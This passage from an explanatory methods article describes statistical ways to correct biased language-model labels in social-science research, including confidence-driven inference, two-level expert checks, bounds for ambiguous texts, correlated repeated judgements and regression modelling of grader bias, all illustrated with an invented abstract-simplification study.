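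Poor predictions widen the corrected estimate's confidence interval but don't bias the estimate, at least in large samples. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, using labels that were 90% accurate without correction produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true coefficient only 40% of the time. The correction restored the intended coverage.

Confidence-driven inference uses the model's stated confidence to help choose which texts an expert checks. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) had a language model label each text and then state how likely its answer was to be correct. As human labels came in, a second program learned to predict the model's errors from these confidence scores. Texts with larger predicted errors were more likely to be checked, and the estimate weights each checked text to correct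 for this, as in the example with the flagged abstracts.

The method also adjusts how much the estimate relies on the model:

Corrected average = average over all texts of [λ × model label + (checked / π) × (human label − λ × model label)]

Setting λ = 1 with equal probabilities gives the basic correction, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the model's labels. The method picks the λ that gives the smallest error, so a poor grader doesn't widen the interval. In the invented study, the best values would be about 0.86 for the originals and 0.73 for the simplified versions, and the interval with 100 random checks would shrink from 9.0 to 8.5 points either way. Gligorić and colleagues tested the full method on politeness, stance and political bias, and it needed over 25% fewer human labels in each.

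### When the expert labels are wrong too

All three methods move the grader's results towards the expert's labels, so they reproduce whatever bias those labels have. If anchoring leads the expert to miss most of the grader's errors, as in the previous section's example, most of the false difference remains after the correction.

Chew and Williams tested this in simulations where two ordinary coders labelled the checked texts. The true coefficient was 1. Treating the coders' majority label as the truth produced estimates that were 0.41 to 0.85 too low, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value. Majority voting failed because both coders tended to make mistakes on the same hard texts.

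Their solution checks labels at two levels. In the simulations, coders labelled a random 10% of the texts, and an expert then ruled on a random 10% to 25% of those, with disputed texts more likely to reach her in two of the three scenarios. The method uses her rulings to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. Compared with using her rulings alone, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17%, both in simulations and on real Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. When the coders were very unreliable and the expert reviewed few texts, the method barely reduced the error, but it didn't increase it. The method also reproduces any misunderstanding the expert has of the codebook.

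### Twenty-one remedies on real data

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tried such remedies in the experiment where model labels led to a wrong conclusion for about a third of the hypotheses. They chose texts for human labelling at random, by lowest confidence, or by predicted error. They then used the human labels alone, replaced the model's labels with them on the checked texts, or applied a statistical correction. The last two options also required a model, which they chose in one of three ways, so they tested 21 combinations in all. How they used the labels mattered much more than how they chose the texts.

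Swapping in the human labels did little to reduce false positives, which stayed at 30% to 38%, because a few labels correct only a few errors. In the invented study, an expert who fixes the labels of 100 of the 2,000 texts removes 5% of the errors, and the false difference falls from 6 points to 5.7.

With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%. Confidence-driven inference reduced it to the intended 5% with the same number of human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it considerably. However, the corrections missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mixtures did, by up to 60 percentage points. This is partly because uncorrected mixtures report more effects of every kind, including false ones.

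With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, and on average none of the methods that used model labels did better. Human labels alone also had the lowest rate of false positives for any given rate of missed effects. The theoretical guarantee that adding a model with a well-chosen λ should never hurt applies to large samples, and many of the tasks had rare categories, for which 1,000 texts may contain only a handful of positive cases. The models were also often inaccurate, with average F1 scores below 0.5 on some tasks, so the corrections had little to gain from their labels. A current grader with a full codebook might do better, but the experiment didn't test one.

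Baumann and colleagues recommend human labels alone or confidence-driven inference when a false positive would be the worse error, and uncorrected mixtures when missing an effect would be worse, as in a replication. The second recommendation is hard to accept for a comparison like the invented study's, where a false-positive rate of 30% would make a positive result nearly worthless. It is safer there to calculate the difference both with the correction and from the expert's labels alone. The grader has helped only if the corrected interval is clearly narrower.

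### Bounds for texts without a single right label

Every correction so far assumes that each text has one right label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which disputes the priority of human labels, offers an alternative for texts on which the codebook allows two readings. The team marks these texts as ambiguous and calculates the result twice:

Lowest share = share of all texts that are clear and labelled "supports"

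Highest share = lowest share + share of ambiguous texts

Suppose 35% of the abstracts in each condition clearly support the claim and another 10% could go either way. The share that supports the claim is then between 35% and 45% in each condition, so the difference between conditions can be anything from −10 to +10 points, depending on how labelers classify the ambiguous abstracts. A better codebook rule would narrow this range, but more labels would not.

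Several models label every text, and their disagreement is a first guess at which texts are ambiguous. Experts then judge only a random sample, and the basic correction uses their judgments to adjust the guess, with "ambiguous" as the label in place of "supports".

Nakamura, Tan and Yean applied this to a study of which countries present climate change as a security threat in United Nations speeches. They reviewed a random sample of 200 of the roughly 4,500 passages and found 24 ambiguous. For example, one speaker called climate change a grave threat to humankind's survival but never mentioned the Security Council, which the study's definition also required. Both the uncorrected model labels and design-based supervised learning gave fairly precise estimates, but other defensible readings of the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

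The bounds are a worst case. To reach +10 points in the invented study, a reader would have to count every ambiguous simplified abstract, and no ambiguous original, as support. A consistent coder would do that only if the ambiguity differed between the two versions. The real range is probably narrower, but the bounds don't show by how much. They also depend on someone's judgement of which texts are ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues advise marking a text as ambiguous whenever a defensible alternative remains, because missing an ambiguous text makes the bounds too narrow.

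### Estimating errors from repeated judgements

A team with few or no expert labels might try to infer the grader's error rates by having it label the same texts repeatedly. A latent-class model treats the true label as unknown and each run as a noisy measurement of it. Suppose the grader labels every text ten times with independent errors. Texts that support the claim might get about nine "supports" labels, and the others about one. The team could then estimate the error rates from these two clusters without any expert labels.

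Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested whether the errors are in fact independent. Seven open-weight models judged ten times each whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. The repeated judgements of an item were highly correlated, and the effective number of independent ratings is:

Effective ratings = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

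where *N* is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same item. On the main set of questions, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten runs were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. At a correlation of 0.8, even infinitely many runs would be worth only 1.25.

Under the standard latent-class model, ten matching answers count as strong evidence that the answer is right. The model's 95% intervals for the rate at which a grader accepted wrong answers missed the true rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Zhang and Martinez added a term for the correlation between repeated answers, and about 90% of the intervals on the main set then contained the true rate. But these intervals were 53 percentage points wide on average. The width reflects how little information the repeats provide, and it makes the intervals of little use to a team looking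 for a 6-point difference.

When Zhang and Martinez extend the model to estimate the effect of a treatment, they also assume that the grader's error rates don't depend on the treatment. In the invented study, they do. Suppose the model correctly estimated the sensitivity at 90% but used an average false-positive rate of 10% for both conditions. Correcting the reported shares with these rates would change 39% to 36.25% for the originals and 45% to 43.75% for the simplified versions. The false difference would grow from 6 points to 7.5. The team could estimate the error rates separately for each condition, but a grader that treats a missing interval as a sign of support will probably do so in all ten runs, so the repeats wouldn't reveal the error.

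Even a few expert labels help more than further model runs. In settings where graders accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, revealing the correct answer for 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated share from 12 points to 3. This result overstates the benefit because the revealed items had almost the same mix of right and wrong answers as the whole set. Zhang and Martinez note that when a team has a random expert sample and only needs a share, sampling-based methods rely on fewer assumptions.

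### Modelling the grader's bias directly

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, take another approach at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They put human and model scores into one regression, with terms for who graded the text and for what kind of text it was. Adapted to the invented study's yes-or-no labels, the regression is:

Log odds of "supports" = *a* + *b* × grader + *c* × simplified + *d* × grader × simplified

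"Grader" is 1 for the model's labels and 0 for the expert's, and "simplified" is 1 for simplified texts. The term *b* is the grader's general leniency or strictness, and *c* is the effect of simplification according to the expert's labels. The term *d* is the grader's extra leniency towards simplified texts only, the differential error that creates the false finding. With the example's shares, *b* is −0.04, *c* is 0 and *d* is 0.25, so the grader's odds of choosing "supports" for simplified texts are about 1.28 times what they would be with its general strictness alone.

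Without *d*, the regression would blend the expert's zero difference with the grader's 6 points, and if most of the labels came from the grader, *c* would mostly reflect the grader. Dubois and colleagues leave *d* out of the regression in their first comparison of two AI systems, and add it only when they ask whether graders favour their own model family.

The approach can also explain poor agreement. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha between human and model graders was below zero, but almost all the disagreement arose because the human graders generally gave higher scores. Removing these constant differences made agreement much higher. A constant difference mostly cancels in a comparison between conditions, so a low alpha of this kind would matter less than a large *d*. The data were simulated, so the examples show how the method works but not how often real graders behave this way.

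Dubois and colleagues recommend fitting several versions of the regression and keeping the one that predicts best. With a small expert sample, this can remove *d*, the term that matters most. If the expert checks 100 texts per condition, the 95% interval for the grader's 6 points of extra leniency extends about 9 points either way, so the data will often be compatible with no bias. A team that then drops *d* and trusts the grader's difference will report the false finding, so the term should stay in even when it is not significant.
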